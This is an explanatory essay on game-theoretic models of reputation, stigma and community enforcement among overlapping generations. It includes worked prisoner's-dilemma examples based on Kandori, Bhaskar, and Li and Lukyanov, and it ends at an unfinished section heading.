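# Reputation and public stigma as enforcement of cooperation between overlapping generations

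## Why a single meeting gives no reason to cooperate

Under community enforcement, people cooperate because mistreating one partner brings punishment from other members of the population, even if the victim never meets the offender again. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) extended the theory of long-term relationships to this case, in which people change partners over time. The punishment usually works through reputation. Someone who cheats gets a bad name, or in the simplest models a single visible mark called a stigma, and later partners refuse to cooperate with that person even though they were not cheated themselves.

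Some economists study reputation and stigma in a population of overlapping generations, where people enter and leave at different dates, so young and old always coexist. "Young" and "old" can also mean career stages, such as a new firm and an established one. The usual reasons for treating a partner decently are weak in such a population because the partner may never come back and the person deciding may be about to leave. A single meeting between two strangers shows how much of the incentive to cooperate reputation has to supply.

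### One meeting

The standard model of such a meeting is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. To defect is to take advantage of the partner: ship bad goods, withhold payment, shirk. The players choose at the same moment and cannot sign a contract that a court would enforce. In the notation of Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, mutual cooperation pays each player 1 and mutual defection pays 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff b, which is larger than 1, and the cooperator gets −ℓ, where ℓ is the exploitation loss. With b = 3 and ℓ = 0.5, one player's payoffs look like this:

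| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | −ℓ = −0.5 |
| **Player defects** | b = 3 | 0 |

If the partner cooperates, a player gets 1 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so the gain from defecting is g = b − 1 = 2. If the partner defects, the player gets −0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so defecting saves 0.5. Defection strictly dominates cooperation because it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the partner does. But two players who both defect get 0 each, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating.

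Trusting the partner does not give a player a reason to cooperate, because with these payoffs the gain from defecting rises with trust. A player who believes that the partner will cooperate with probability p expects to gain 2p + 0.5(1 − p) by defecting, which is 0.65 at p = 0.1 and 1.85 at p = 0.9.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. The equilibrium is strict if anyone who changes alone ends up worse off. Mutual defection is strict here because a player who switches to cooperation loses 0.5. If ℓ were zero, that player would lose nothing, and mutual defection would still be a Nash equilibrium but not a strict one. This distinction becomes important when strangers have to do the punishing.

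The payoffs in the table are unusual because a cheat and a victim get 2.5 between them, while two cooperators get only 2. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the game theory, excludes such payoffs by adding the condition that g be less than 1 + ℓ, which gives mutual cooperation the largest total payoff. Li and Lukyanov do not use this condition. It matters most when a pair could take turns exploiting each other, which people who meet only once cannot do.

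### A known last meeting

If the same two people will meet again, each can have a reason to cooperate, because the other can respond to their behavior. This is direct reciprocity, and it can fail when both know which meeting will be their last.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts an eighteenth-century example from David Hume. Two neighbouring farmers have corn that ripens on successive days, and each needs the other's help with the harvest. Once the first farmer's crop is in, he will have no reason to return the favour. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, so, in Hume's words, "both of us lose our harvests for want of mutual confidence and security".

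The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to any known number of meetings, even a thousand. Suppose there are three. The third is a single prisoner's dilemma with no meeting after it, so both players defect. In the second, they know that both will defect in the third whatever happens now, so cooperating can earn no reward and they defect again. They defect in the first meeting for the same reason.

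Real people, however, cooperate in long games of fixed length about as much as in games with no fixed end, except in the last few rounds. The argument also assumes that each player is certain the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. If a player suspects even slightly that the partner might not always defect, it can be sensible to cooperate for a while. These are serious objections to the long chain of reasoning, but they don't affect its first step, which concerns the last meeting. A person in the last meeting of their life faces one prisoner's dilemma with nothing after it. Defection is then the dominant choice, whether or not the other player is rational. For this reason, in Li and Lukyanov's model, where players live for two meetings, strategic players (those who choose whatever maximizes their expected payoff) always defect when old.

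### How much the future weighs

Players give future meetings less weight than the present one for two reasons. First, they prefer a payoff now to the same payoff later. The discount factor δ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next meeting. Second, they may no longer be in the population by the next meeting. The survival probability γ is the chance that a player still is, so a player's expected life is 1/(1 − γ) meetings, or ten when γ = 0.9.

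The weight on the next meeting is the product of δ and γ, which is 0.855 when δ = 0.95 and γ = 0.9. In most models of repeated games only this product matters, so many authors combine the two into a single number. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, keeps them separate because survival also determines who is in the population. Swapping the values, so that δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.95, leaves the product unchanged but doubles the expected life from ten meetings to twenty. A population of longer-lived people contains more experienced people and fewer newcomers, which can change how everyone behaves.

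Cooperation also depends on how lives end. With a constant survival probability γ, someone who has had fifty meetings can expect as many more as a newcomer can, and nobody ever knows that a meeting is their last. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) models lifetimes this way. A shop that might go bankrupt in any year is closer to this case, while a partner who will retire from a firm in June is closer to having a life of fixed length, where people know when the end will come. Cooperation is harder to sustain when lifetimes are fixed, because there are always some people with no future to protect.

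Impatience alone does not explain why strangers cheat. At a weight of 0.855, a future in which every meeting pays 1 is worth 0.855/0.145, or about 5.9, today, which is nearly three times the gain of 2 from defecting. The prospect of losing those future payoffs could therefore deter people from defecting, but only if the payoffs depended on what people do now.

### Partners change and lives end

Random matching removes that connection. In this set-up, which Wolitzky traces to a 1979 model by Rosenthal, the population is paired at random in every period and each pair plays once. Players see only what their own partner did. In a population of 1,000, the chance of drawing the same partner next time is one in 999. Over a life of ten meetings, the chance of meeting the first partner again is below one in a hundred. Theorists often assume a population so large that this chance is zero.

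When partners change, a victim cannot retaliate against a cheat, and the cheat's next partner does not know what happened. Because lives end, the old would have nothing to lose even if retaliation were possible. Li and Lukyanov combine these two problems in a simple model. Each person plays once when young, against an old partner, and once when old, against a young one. No pair meets twice. Without further information, a young person's conduct has no effect on anything that happens later, so both meetings are in effect single meetings.

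In small populations, people can sometimes sustain cooperation with no information beyond their own experience. In an example from Kandori, a person who has been cheated starts cheating others, and the damage eventually comes back to the original cheater. This takes longer in larger populations and never happens in an infinite one. According to Wolitzky, cooperation in very large populations requires that either particular people keep meeting each other or people can find out something about their current partner.

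### Records

A player's record is whatever their current partner can observe about their past. It may be a full history, a count of past defections, a star rating or one bit, and it need not include a name. A fixed rule updates the record after each meeting, and the next partner sees it before choosing how to act. The record therefore supplies the connection missing from a single meeting, since a player's conduct today may change what the next partner does. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) compares a good reputation to a bond that a trader forfeits by cheating. The bond can work even if any two traders seldom meet, provided that the others learn how each has behaved.

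A young workshop receives its first order from an established buyer, who has kept to the terms. The workshop could ship inferior parts and keep the savings. The buyer will not order again in any case, so the workshop loses nothing by angering it. A trade association could change this by verifying the incident and marking the workshop's record, which the next firm to deal with the workshop can see. By then the workshop is the established party and wants the newcomer's trust. If the newcomer sees the mark and refuses to rely on the workshop, the workshop loses from having cheated. Cheating stops being worthwhile once that loss, discounted to the present, exceeds the gain g.

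Online marketplaces work on a similar principle. A buyer and a seller on eBay may live thousands of miles apart and trade only once, and courts get involved only in the worst cases. Wolitzky describes how a cheated user leaves a bad rating, and people who had no part in the deal then trade with someone else.

A record also changes what people believe about each other. Suppose some people are honest agents, committed to cooperating with partners whose record is clear and defecting against partners with a stigma. Take 100 old people, 60 honest and 40 strategic. None of the honest ones has a stigma, but half of the strategic ones picked one up when they were young, so an old partner with a stigma is certainly strategic. The other 80 old people have clear records, and 60 of them are honest. When a young person sees that an old partner's record is clear, the chance that the partner is honest therefore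 rises from 60 to 75 per cent. In general, by Bayes' rule, if π is the honest share and a is the chance that a strategic old person has a clear record, the chance that a partner with a clear record is honest is π/(π + (1 − π)a). Here π = 0.6 and a = 0.5, which gives 0.75.

A partner's clear record is only partly reassuring, because one in four such partners is a strategic old person who will defect anyway.

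### Two questions for any such norm

Young people who cooperate to keep a clear record give up g now, and sometimes suffer the loss ℓ when an old partner turns out to be strategic. They benefit later only if their next partner looks at the record and acts on it. If everyone expects newcomers to defect regardless of the record, a clear one brings no benefit, and a young strategic person may as well defect. The value of a good reputation therefore depends on what people expect of each other as well as on their patience. The record gives the old no reason to cooperate, because nobody will consult it after they leave.

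The other question is why a stranger would punish. In a prisoner's dilemma, punishing seems to require no sacrifice, since defecting gives the higher payoff anyway. The difficulty is giving people a reason to defect against marked partners while still cooperating with clear ones. Clark and colleagues raise this problem for image scoring, an older model from biology in which people improve their image by helping and help only those whose own image is good. If helping requires the same sacrifice and improves the helper's image by the same amount whoever the partner is, then it is worthwhile either with everyone, including cheats, or with no one. A person will treat the deserving and the undeserving differently only when the sacrifice and the benefit are exactly equal, and even then has no particular reason to favor the deserving.

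Such a norm is at best a weak equilibrium, and a small change in payoffs can undo it. A sturdier norm has to make a stranger strictly better off refusing to cooperate with a marked partner. That might be true because the partner is likely to defect, so cooperating would only bring a loss, or because being kind to cheats would hurt the stranger's own reputation.

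## Cooperation among people with finite, overlapping lives

People who will soon leave a group can still have a reason to cooperate if the group continues without them and its members know what happened before. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer 1986) shows this for organizations that last forever while their members come and go. Each career is finite, but the organization has no last period from which backward induction could start. The oldest member has no future in the organization and so does not work. The others work because they want their colleagues to work when they are old themselves.

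### An organization with three members

In a simple example, an organization has one young, one middle-aged and one old member. Each stays for three periods, and at the end of every period the old member retires and a new young one joins. A member who works gives up 1 unit of payoff, and each of the three members, including the worker, gains 0.6. The worker is therefore 0.4 worse off, while the other two gain 1.2 between them. If there were only one period, nobody would work.

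Suppose instead that the young and the middle-aged work, the old do not, and if a young or middle-aged member ever shirks, nobody works again. With two people working, everyone receives 1.2. The young and the middle-aged are left with 0.2 each after subtracting their effort, and the old member keeps the full 1.2. A career is worth 1.6, compared with 0 if nobody works.

A middle-aged member who shirks gains 0.4 now and loses 1.2 in the next period. A young member who shirks also gains 0.4, but loses 0.2 in the next period and 1.2 in the one after, or 1.4 in total before discounting. With a discount factor δ, the middle-aged member will work if 1.2δ is at least 0.4, which requires δ to be at least 1/3. The young member will work if 0.2δ + 1.2δ² is at least 0.4, which requires a higher δ, at least 1/2, because most of the loss is two periods away.

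Cooperation here depends on the overlap. If the same three people joined and left together, they would share a known last period, and by backward induction nobody would ever work.

Cremer also found that it can be best to give the youngest workers the most arduous tasks. The example suggests that this is because a patient young member has more to lose than a middle-aged one, and so will put up with more before shirking becomes attractive. Impatient members are worse off under this arrangement. Kim and Morooka (2023), in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, asked what such groups could achieve if people simply did as they were told, and found that the best plans give people more early in life than late. With δ = 1/2, the career in the example is worth 0.6 to someone who has just joined. A career with the idle period at the start would be worth 1.35, but it would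 require the old to work, which they have no reason to do.

The punishment also falls hardest on people who did not shirk. If the middle-aged member shirks, that person loses 1.2 in the next period, or 0.8 after subtracting the gain from shirking, and then retires. The young colleague, who worked, loses 1.4 over the next two periods, and everyone who joins later loses 1.6 over a whole career. When people deal with each other in pairs, a personal record avoids this, because the next partner can refuse to cooperate with the offender and still cooperate with everyone else.

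### When everyone knows the whole past

Under a folk theorem, players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved one for people with finite lives. (This is a different paper from the one on community enforcement.) The players can come close to any mutually beneficial outcome if they live and overlap for long enough. Smith (1992), in *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games*, proved similar results. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, point out that both papers assume newcomers know everything that happened before they arrived.

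Long lives help because people stop cooperating only near the end. In the three-member organization, each member is idle for a third of their career, and a career yields 1.6 instead of the 2.4 possible if everyone always worked. Suppose instead that careers last 30 periods, one member leaves every ten periods, and members are idle only in their final period. All three then work in 27 of the 30 periods, and each keeps 0.8 per period. A member keeps 0.2 in each of the two periods when a colleague is about to leave, and 1.2 in their own last period. The career yields 23.2 out of a possible 24, or about 97 per cent.

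Kandori's theorem also solves the problem of how to reward punishers. In many games, players who hold an offender to a low payoff also lower their own payoffs, so they need a reward afterwards. In an ordinary repeated game, the offender is still playing when the reward arrives, and if whatever benefits the punishers also benefits the offender, the reward cancels the punishment. Theorists, including Smith, usually exclude such games by assuming "full dimensionality", which means roughly that the players' payoffs can vary independently. Kandori does not need this assumption because the punishers can collect their reward after the offender has left the game.

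These theorems show that cooperation is possible when people know enough and live long enough, but not that it will happen. In the three-member organization, it is also an equilibrium for nobody ever to work.

### When people see only the recent past

In *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, Bhaskar (1998) asked whether cooperation survives when people know little about how earlier generations treated each other. He used Paul Samuelson's 1958 model of an economy in which people have a perishable good when young and nothing when old. Everyone would be better off if the young always gave some of it to the old. But the old cannot return the gift, so a young person who gives has to hope for a gift from the next generation.

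Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, use a simple version of this game. Each person chooses once, either to give to their predecessor or to keep everything, and then depends on the choice of their successor:

| | Successor gives | Successor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Person gives** | 50 | 15 |
| **Person keeps** | 70 | 30 |

If people can see every earlier choice, they can follow a rule of giving as long as everyone before them gave. Under this rule, giving yields 50 and keeping yields 30.

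If people see only what their immediate predecessor did, an obvious norm is to give to those who gave and refuse those who did not. Under this norm, someone whose predecessor kept everything should keep everything too, but then their own successor will refuse them and they will end up with 30. If they give instead, their successor will give to them and they will end up with 50. As Offerman and colleagues note, nobody wants to carry out the punishment. If nobody punishes, someone who keeps everything gets 70, and the norm collapses.

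A longer memory does not help if it is still finite. *Lecture 14* (Pei, 2023) gives the proof, which is easiest to follow when Ann, Ben, Carla and Dan choose in turn and each can see only the previous two choices. Carla can see what Ann did, but Dan cannot, so Dan will respond to Carla in the same way whether Ann gave or kept. Since Carla's options have the same consequences in both cases, she will choose the same action in both, unless she is exactly indifferent. Ben foresees that Carla will ignore Ann's conduct, so he has no reason to consider it either. Nobody will therefore reward Ann for giving, and she keeps everything. The same reasoning works for any finite memory. It resembles backward induction, but it starts from the last person who can see an act and does not require a last meeting.

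Yoon (2001) reached a similar conclusion in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability* for certain classes of games in which newcomers see only recent history. An anti-folk theorem is a proof that players cannot sustain cooperation.

### Randomizing, and why it fails

The proof doesn't cover the case where people might be exactly indifferent between giving and keeping. Bhaskar showed that if people can randomize, they can sustain gifts even when they know very little. In the game above, suppose everyone gives to a predecessor who gave, and tosses a coin to decide whether to give to one who kept. A giver gets 50. Someone who keeps gets 70 or 30 with equal probability, which also averages 50. Since giving and keeping are worth the same, no one gains by breaking the rule, and everyone gives.

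Like image scoring, this rule gives people no reason of their own to favor the deserving. To test whether such an equilibrium is robust, theorists use John Harsanyi's method of adding a small random amount to each person's payoffs, which only that person knows. An equilibrium is purifiable if behavior close to it is still an equilibrium after this change. In almost all one-shot games with finitely many choices, equilibria that involve randomizing are purifiable. People's choices then depend on their private payoffs instead of chance, but still look random to everyone else.

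Bhaskar's equilibrium fails the test. Suppose some people slightly enjoy giving and others slightly dislike it. Almost nobody is then indifferent between giving and keeping, so people act on their tastes. They ignore what their predecessor did, because it does not affect their payoff and their successor will not see it. Givers and keepers therefore have the same chance p of receiving a gift. Giving is worth 15 + 35p on average and keeping is worth 30 + 40p, so keeping is better by at least 15. A slight enjoyment of giving cannot make up the difference, so everyone keeps.

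Bhaskar and colleagues extended the result to a large class of games in which people move one at a time and all but perhaps one of them have finite lives and cannot see the distant past. In these games the only purifiable equilibria are Markov equilibria, in which people respond to past events, such as a betrayal, only if those events still affect the payoffs available now. The result also applies when the good is perfectly divisible. People can then sustain efficient gifts without randomizing, but the small payoff variations still destroy the arrangement.

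This argument assumes that the variations in taste are unrelated to the predecessor's conduct. If people disliked giving to a selfish predecessor even slightly more than to a generous one, past conduct would affect their payoffs directly and the argument would no longer apply. Such resentment is common, so the anti-folk theorem is better evidence about norms that rest on self-interest alone than about norms in general.

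### Messages between generations

Lagunoff and Matsui (2004), in *Organizations and overlapping generations games*, studied organizations whose members know nothing about the time before they joined except what their predecessor tells them. When sending a message lowers the sender's payoff, a folk theorem holds only if members care about their successors, because a departing member who doesn't care would not send one. If members do care and messages are public, cooperation is possible when the loss from sending a message is small enough or the concern for successors is strong enough.

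Members of these organizations sometimes punish an offense long after both the victim and the offender have left. Lagunoff and Matsui found that without this arrangement, altruism can prevent cooperation that would otherwise be possible. One plausible reason is that people who care about their successors are reluctant to start a conflict that the successors will inherit.

Bhaskar and colleagues observe that even if everyone can brief a successor, there is an equilibrium in which nobody does. They also doubt that people would always report truthfully. An owner about to sell a firm, for instance, will describe whichever history raises the price, so the buyer learns nothing from the description.

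Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff (2006), in *A "Super" Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games*, studied dynasties of almost completely altruistic players. Each player lives for one period but values their successors' payoffs as a patient person values their own future. If everyone could see the past, the game would be equivalent to an ordinary repeated one between players who live forever. But each player receives only a private message from their predecessor. With three or more dynasties, almost any feasible payoffs can then arise in equilibrium. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, for example, a dynasty can get less than it would if everyone always defected.

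This is possible partly because a player with a discount factor of 0.99 directly controls only 1 per cent of the dynasty's payoff, while later generations determine the rest, and partly because people alive at the same time can hold conflicting beliefs about the past. After some histories, players in these equilibria cannot pass on everything their successors need to know. Anderlini and colleagues proved that equilibria with payoffs that an ordinary repeated game cannot produce always involve such mismatched beliefs. Adding public messages would not eliminate the bad equilibria, since players could ignore the messages.

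### Records that combine old and new conduct

A less detailed record can sometimes support more cooperation. In an example from Bhaskar and colleagues, each person can give up 1 so that their predecessor receives 2, and sees only how many of the last two people gave. The rule is to give if both did and otherwise to keep. If everyone has given so far, a giver gives up 1 and later receives 2, while someone who keeps receives nothing.

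If one person keeps instead of giving, the next sees a count of one, most likely because their predecessor has just broken the rule. If so, the next count will be at most one whatever this person does, and their own successor will refuse them. Giving would cost 1 and bring nothing in return, so the person is strictly better off punishing, and the rule survives small variations in payoffs. If the record listed the two acts separately, people could disregard the older one, and the anti-folk theorem would apply. A single total prevents this. But one lapse ends the giving forever, so the innocent suffer here too.

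Money may also carry information about the past. Bhaskar (1994), in *Sustaining Inter-Generational Altruism When Social Memory Is Bounded*, suggested that money could make up for a society's limited memory. Someone who holds a coin has presumably given something up for it, and the next person does not need to know what it was.

The anti-folk theorem also depends on people moving one at a time. When two people choose simultaneously, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each can respond to a past event because they expect the other to respond to it too. Bhaskar and colleagues give an example of a simultaneous-move game in which players look back only one period and still have strict incentives to follow the norm. Their theorem therefore leaves open whether a short record can support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

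## How a single mark makes the young cooperate

A one-bit record can lead some self-interested people to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even if each has only two meetings in a lifetime. Li and Lukyanov show this with a model in which part of the population is honest on principle. A young person who cares only about payoffs may cooperate with an older partner to reach old age with a clear record, because some of the next generation will cooperate only with people whose record is clear.

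### Two meetings and one stigma

The model has two large groups. In every period, each young member of one group meets an old member of the other, and they play the prisoner's dilemma once. The two groups are alike, so one calculation covers both. Li and Lukyanov have in mind settings such as a laboratory, a family firm or a small trade network, where juniors first deal with established members and later become established themselves.

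Everyone starts with a clear record. A person who defects against a cooperator gets a stigma, and any other outcome, including defecting against a defector, leaves the record unchanged. Only the person's next partner sees whether there is a stigma, and does so before choosing an action. The partner does not learn the person's name or anything else about the past.

A share π of the population consists of honest agents, who act according to their partner's record, and the rest are strategic. Nobody can tell by looking at a partner whether that partner is honest or strategic. For simplicity, a payoff in old age counts as much as one in youth.

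The payoffs are the same as in the single meeting described at the start, including the temptation payoff b, except that the exploitation loss ℓ varies between strategic agents. Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and each person knows only their own. For instance, an unpaid bill that would ruin a small firm might barely affect one with ample reserves. Because of these private differences, nobody in the model has to randomize. Given their own loss, each person almost always strictly prefers one action, but a partner who does not know that loss can only estimate the chance of cooperation.

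### Who reaches old age with a clear record

Strategic old people defect, because this is their last meeting. Honest old people cooperate, because every young partner still has a clear record.

Young people defect when their old partner has a stigma, for reasons explained below. When the partner's record is clear, honest young people cooperate, while strategic ones decide based on their exploitation loss. The smaller the loss, the less they risk by cooperating, so there must be a cutoff x. They cooperate if their loss is at most x and defect if it is larger. Because all losses between 0 and 1 are equally likely, x is also the share of strategic young people who cooperate with a clear partner.

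A strategic person gets a stigma if, when young, they meet an honest partner (probability π) and have a loss above the cutoff x (probability 1 − x). Their chance of reaching old age with a stigma is therefore π(1 − x). Honest people never get one, because they defect only against partners with a stigma, and those partners defect too.

Suppose that 40 per cent of people are honest and that x is 0.5. A strategic person then has a 20 per cent chance of getting a stigma. Out of 1,000 old people, 400 are honest, 480 are strategic with a clear record, and 120 are strategic with a stigma. In general, the share of old people with a clear record is

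m(x) = 1 − π(1 − π)(1 − x),

and by Bayes' rule the chance that one of them is honest is

h(x) = π/m(x).

Here that is 400 out of 880, or about 45 per cent.

A young person also has to think about the next meeting. Someone who is old and clear will meet a young partner who is either honest, and so certain to cooperate, or strategic, and so likely to cooperate with probability x. The chance of meeting cooperation is therefore

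q(x) = π + (1 − π)x,

which is 0.7 in this case. For someone with a stigma the chance is zero.

The two beliefs move in opposite directions when x rises. If more strategic young people cooperate, a clear record becomes more valuable in old age, because more of the young will cooperate with whoever has one. But it also becomes less informative, because fewer strategic people have betrayed anyone, so more of them have the same clear record as honest people. If all of them cooperated when young, nobody would have a stigma, and a young person would learn nothing from a clear record.

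### What a strategic young person compares

A strategic person who reaches old age with a clear record will defect, and will get b if the young partner cooperates. A clear record is therefore worth bq(x) on average. With a stigma, old age is worth nothing, because every young partner will defect. A young person who faces a clear partner has to weigh these outcomes:

| | Partner is honest (chance h) | Partner is strategic (chance 1 − h) |
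|---|---|---|
| **Young person cooperates** | 1 now, clear record | −ℓ now, clear record |
| **Young person defects** | b now, stigma | 0 now, clear record |

If the partner is honest, defecting brings an extra b − 1 now but sacrifices a clear record worth bq. If the partner is strategic, defecting avoids the loss ℓ and does no harm to the record, since the partner defected as well. Cooperating is better on average when

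h(x)[bq(x) − (b − 1)] is larger than (1 − h(x))ℓ.

The left side is the advantage of cooperating with an honest partner, multiplied by the chance that the partner is honest. The right side is the expected loss from trusting a strategic one. A patient person with a valuable record may still defect if the partner is probably strategic, because defecting is then unlikely to damage the record.

In equilibrium, the cutoff people expect must also be the one they choose. If b = 1.5, π = 0.4 and people expect a cutoff of 0.5, a clear record is worth 1.05 and the two sides of the condition are equal at a loss of about 0.46. Strategic people with losses between 0.46 and 0.5 would then defect, although they were expected to cooperate, so 0.5 is not an equilibrium cutoff.

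To find a cutoff that confirms itself, set ℓ equal to x and make the two sides equal. Multiplying both by m(x) gives

π[1 − b + bq(x)] = (1 − π)(1 − π + πx)x.

Substituting the expression for q(x) and collecting terms turns this into a quadratic equation:

A + Bx − Cx² = 0,

where A = π[1 − b(1 − π)], B = (1 − π)[(b + 1)π − 1] and C = π(1 − π). A solution between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium cutoff. It is also possible that no strategic young person cooperates, or that all of them do, and for some values of b and π the model has more than one equilibrium.

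The same two economists, Lukyanov and Li (2025), had earlier used guilt to similar effect in *Belief Diversity and Cooperation*. They studied a single meeting in which a strategic player who defects against an honest one suffers a moral cost larger than the gain b − 1. In the overlapping-generations model, the value of the lost record, bq, replaces this moral cost. Lukyanov and Li had already sketched such a replacement in the earlier paper, where they described a population in which anyone who betrays an honest partner becomes known as strategic and nobody wants to deal with that person afterwards. However, concern for a record cannot restrain people in the last meeting of their lives, as guilt could.

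### An example with numbers

If b = 1.5 and π = 0.4, defecting against a cooperator brings a gain of 0.5, and two people in five are honest. The coefficients are A = 0.04, B = 0 and C = 0.24, so x² = 0.04/0.24 = 1/6 and x is about 0.408. About 41 per cent of strategic young people cooperate when the old partner's record is clear.

The other quantities follow from this cutoff:

| | Value |
|---|---|
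| Chance that a strategic person reaches old age with a stigma, π(1 − x) | 0.237 |
| Share of old people with a clear record, m | 0.858 |
| Chance that a clear old partner is honest, h | 0.466 |
| Chance that a clear old person meets cooperation, q | 0.645 |
| Value of a clear record to a strategic person, bq | 0.967 |

A strategic young person whose loss is exactly 0.408 should be indifferent between the two actions. Cooperating yields 0.466 − 0.534 × 0.408, or 0.248, in the first meeting and 0.967 in the second, for a total of about 1.216. Defecting yields 0.466 × 1.5, or 0.699, in the first meeting. The record then stays clear only if the partner is strategic, so the second meeting is worth 0.534 × 0.967, or 0.516, and the total is again about 1.216.

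Someone with a loss of 0.2, below the cutoff, gets about 1.33 by cooperating, which is more than the 1.216 from defecting. Someone with a loss of 0.8, above the cutoff, would get only 1.01 by cooperating and is better off defecting.

Young people cooperate in 64.5 per cent of meetings with a clear old partner and in none of the others. Since 85.8 per cent of old people are clear, the young cooperate in about 55 per cent of all meetings. Without a record, only the honest young would cooperate, so the rate would be 40 per cent. The stigma adds 21 percentage points of cooperation by strategic people but removes about 6 points of cooperation by honest people, who now refuse to cooperate with stigmatized partners.

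The result depends heavily on what young people believe about who has a clear record. If they ignored how stigma changes the clear group and assumed that 40 per cent of clear partners were honest, as in an earlier version of the paper, the cutoff would be only 0.167. The difference is this large partly because cooperation reinforces itself. When young people have more confidence in clear partners, more of them cooperate, which makes a clear record worth more and gives still others a reason to protect theirs.

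### Why punishing needs no extra incentive

A young person who meets a partner with a stigma can predict that the partner will defect. Honest people never get a stigma, so the partner must be strategic. The partner is also old, and strategic old people always defect. Cooperating would therefore bring a loss of ℓ, while defecting brings 0. Defecting also leaves the young person's own record clear, because the partner did not cooperate. A self-interested young person will therefore punish the partner by defecting, even without a reward for doing so.

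This solves the problem that makes image scoring and the gift-giving norm with a short memory fail. Refusing to cooperate with a defector does not count as an offense here. If every defection were marked, people who punished would damage their own records. Anyone with a loss above zero strictly prefers to punish, so small changes in payoffs would not change that preference.

Punishment can be much harder to arrange when people cannot recognize the offender. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, give an example of a market in which sellers choose how much effort to put into a product and buyers choose between an expensive version and a cheap one. Buyers prefer the expensive version if the seller has taken care and the cheap one if not:

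| Buyer's payoff | Careful seller | Careless seller |
|---|---|---|
| **Buys the expensive version** | 2 | −1 |
| **Buys the cheap version** | 1 | 0 |

Suppose ten buyers and ten sellers meet at random without learning each other's names, and one seller cheats a buyer in the first period. Under the norm, the buyer should buy only the cheap version from then on, so that distrust spreads and sellers as a group suffer for the offense. But nine of the ten sellers are still careful, so in the next period she can expect 1.7 from the expensive version and 0.9 from the cheap one. Punishing would lower her payoff by 0.8. It would also hurt her later, because a careful seller who sees her refuse the expensive version will stop being careful. Deb and González-Díaz prove that this simple norm fails in any such market with more than two sellers, however patient people are.

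In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is always the better choice within a single meeting, so even a punisher who cannot tell the guilty from the innocent gains something immediately. A stigma also directs the punishment at the right person. It would help the cheated buyers in the market too, because they could keep buying the expensive version from careful sellers and refuse to buy it only from a seller they expected to be careless.

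An older model, from *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993), has the same feature. Employers can give an agent either an efficient task that requires trust or a less efficient one in which cheating does less damage. Some agents never cheat, some always do, and "opportunists" weigh the gain from cheating against the harm to their reputation. The most employers can learn about an agent's past is that the agent has cheated at least once. They expect more cheating from such an agent, so it is in their own interest to punish the agent by assigning the less efficient task.

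In Tirole's model, employers sometimes fail to discover past cheating, so a good record is only partly reassuring. In Li and Lukyanov's model, every betrayal is recorded, but a clear record is still a weak guarantee. In the numerical example, 76 per cent of strategic people reach old age with a clear record, some because they cooperated when young and others because they defected against partners who also defected.

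### What depends on the honest

In this model, even a perfectly accurate record that everyone consults cannot create cooperation unless some people are honest and cooperate for reasons other than the record. Without them, every old person would be strategic and would defect whatever their record, so a young person could only lose by cooperating. No one would get a stigma, because there would be no cooperators to betray.

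A small share of honest people is also not enough to make strategic people cooperate. Suppose the strategic young expect all others of their kind to defect. A clear record will then bring cooperation only from honest young people, so it is worth bπ, where π is the honest share. With b = 1.5, this exceeds the gain of 0.5 from defecting only if π is above one third. At an honest share of 30 per cent, strategic people never cooperate in equilibrium, even those who would lose almost nothing if a partner exploited them.

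This requirement is much stronger than the one in the model that made committed types popular in game theory. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) considered two players who meet a known number of times. One might be committed to tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. Suppose a defector gets 1.5 against a cooperator, the cooperator loses 1, and the chance of this commitment is 10 per cent. By their formula, the players then cooperate as long as more than 73 meetings remain, provided they do not settle on an equilibrium that is worse for one of them and better for neither. In a relationship of 1,000 meetings, they cooperate in at least the first 927.

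In Kreps and colleagues' model, a small chance that a player is committed to tit-for-tat is enough to sustain cooperation, because a player who reveals that they are not committed loses the benefits of many later meetings. Li and Lukyanov's model has only one later meeting, so honest people must be numerous enough to make that meeting valuable. A self-interested player in the long relationship imitates tit-for-tat to keep the same partner cooperating, while a strategic young person in the overlapping-generations model imitates an honest one to win the trust of a stranger who has not yet arrived.

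Honesty supports cooperation in this model partly because honest people punish those who have betrayed someone by refusing to cooperate with them. In *Belief Diversity and Cooperation*, honest people cooperate with everyone. If they did so here, an old person with a stigma could still exploit the honest 40 per cent of the young. A clear record would then add only the chance to exploit any strategic young people who cooperate, and in the example none of them would cooperate in any equilibrium.

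Li and Lukyanov take the share of honest people as given, and it is harder to explain why that share would stay large. A strategic person can always copy an honest one, and does better in old age by defecting. In the example, a clear record in old age is worth 0.967 to a strategic person, while an honest person gets at most 0.645. If people imitated whoever was more successful, honesty would tend to decline, and once the honest share fell to one third, strategic people would no longer have an incentive to cooperate. Li and Lukyanov base their idea of honesty on a 1987 model by Robert Frank, who suggested that honest people may survive because others can recognize them by signs that are hard to fake, such as blushing when lying. Nobody can see such signs in the stigma model, so the survival of honest people needs some other explanation.

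### What strategic people want a clear record for

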